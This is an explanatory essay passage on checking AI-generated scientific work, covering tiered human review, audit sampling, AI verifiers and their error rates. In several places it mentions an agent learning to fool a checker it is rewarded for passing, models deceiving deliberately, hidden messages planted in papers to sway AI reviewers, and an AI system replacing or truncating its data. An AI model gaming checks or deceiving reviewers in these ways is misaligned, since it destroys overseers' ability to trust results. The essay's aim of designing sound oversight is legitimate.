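Inspectors have good reason to investigate the cause of each error instead of simply correcting it, because the same cause may have affected other results. For example, if a compound looks promising only because an instrument was faulty, inspectors can use the log to find every other result that used that instrument.

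### Tiered review

Mo suggests three levels of review:

- Automatic checks on everything, such as whether the results are consistent and the files are in the right format.
- Human review of a random sample, and of anything the software flags as unusual.
- Full human review of claims with serious consequences.

The agent would also have to stop for human review at certain points, such as when it moved from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, used a set amount of computing time or became less confident. Mo would let agents explore freely but have their work examined closely once somebody wanted to present it as a finding. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter review there.

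Suppose the biologist's institute produces 1,000 analyses a month. Software checks them all. A statistician reviews 60 chosen at random and 20 that the software flagged, and fully reviews another 20 that people plan to act on. If each review takes 40 minutes, he needs about 67 hours a month, instead of the 667 he would need to review all 1,000. The biologist's list should be among the 20 for full review because she is about to spend a year working on it.

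Simple checks can be useful at the first level. A short program that counted the samples before and after the analysis would have caught the biologist's three missing samples. A similar program could have caught many of the runs in which The AI Scientist v2 replaced its data or used only part of it.

The institute needs to check both the random sample and the flagged results. The American tax authority selects most returns for audit because they look suspicious, but it also audits some at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. If the institute checked only flagged analyses, it would never learn what the software was missing. It also has to count the two groups separately, because flagged analyses probably contain more errors than usual.

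The hardest part is deciding which results have serious consequences. An analysis that someone ran out of curiosity might get only an automatic check and then become the basis for a clinical trial two years later. The institute could review the analysis again whenever someone wanted to use it for a more important purpose, and Pratt's statement of purpose would make this easier. The confidence trigger is less reliable because an agent can be confident and wrong. Lighter review for agents with good records makes sense only while the model and the type of work stay the same.

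### AI systems that check AI work

Another way to cope with the volume is to have AI systems do the checking. Mo objects that if people cannot trust an AI system's research without verifying it, they cannot trust an AI system's verification without verifying that too. Adding a third system to check the second leaves the same problem, so eventually people have to judge for themselves. She adds that AI checkers may systematically miss some failures, such as deliberate deception by a model.

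Mo is right that people have to judge something, but they don't need to judge every result. They can test the checker on cases where they already know the answer and measure how often it is right. Hospitals do this with blood tests, trying them on people whose condition they already know. This is also the argument for relying on AlphaFold2 because of its record, and it stops the regress as long as the people testing the checker are competent and honest.

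When given the logs and code, the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. Suppose it checked 10,000 results, 100 of them faulty, with the same accuracy. People would have to examine the 3,048 results it flagged to find 78 errors, because the other 2,970 would be sound. The 6,952 results it didn't flag would include 22 errors, an error rate of about 0.3% instead of 1%. If a better checker caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound results, people would have to examine just 194.

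These calculations assume that the checker does as well on new work as on the test cases. Luo and colleagues had to plant two of the four faults, data leakage and the misuse of measures, because the systems rarely or never produced them on their own. The auditor was slightly more accurate on these two than on the others, so planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Nobody should put much weight on a checker whose reliability is unknown. The mathematician in Information Age asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the 722 manuscripts, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, but unless someone has measured how often it rejects correct proofs of this kind, its verdict is mainly a reason to ask an expert.

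Checkers may also make the same mistakes as the systems they check. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also reported that year that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

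People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of faults would get past both, but if they had exactly the same weaknesses, 20% would, and the second checker would add nothing. A laboratory that uses several checkers therefore has to test them together on known cases, because it cannot work out their combined reliability from their separate scores.

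Repeated attempts can also defeat a good checker. Google DeepMind's Aletheia combines a system that writes proofs with an AI verifier that reads them and sends back any flaws for revision. If such a verifier wrongly accepted 5% of false proofs, the chance that it would accept at least one of 20 independent attempts at a false theorem would be about 64%, the same as the chance of a false alarm in 20 analyses. Repeated attempts don't make a false proof any more likely to pass Lean's kernel. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind wants to combine the two approaches, using formal languages for certainty and AI systems for arguments that nobody has formalised.

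Authors can also try to fool a checker. Luo and colleagues mention researchers who hid messages in their papers to get better reviews from AI systems, apparently with considerable success. An agent rewarded for passing a check might also learn to fool the checker, so the people who run the checker should keep testing it on cases the agent has never seen.

The biologist's institute could do this on a small scale. A statistician could take 100 old analyses that he knows to be sound, alter 50 of them to exclude samples for a bad reason, and give all 100 to an AI checker. If the checker caught 45 of the altered analyses and wrongly flagged only two of the others, the biologist would have good reason to take it seriously when it questioned the exclusion of her three samples.
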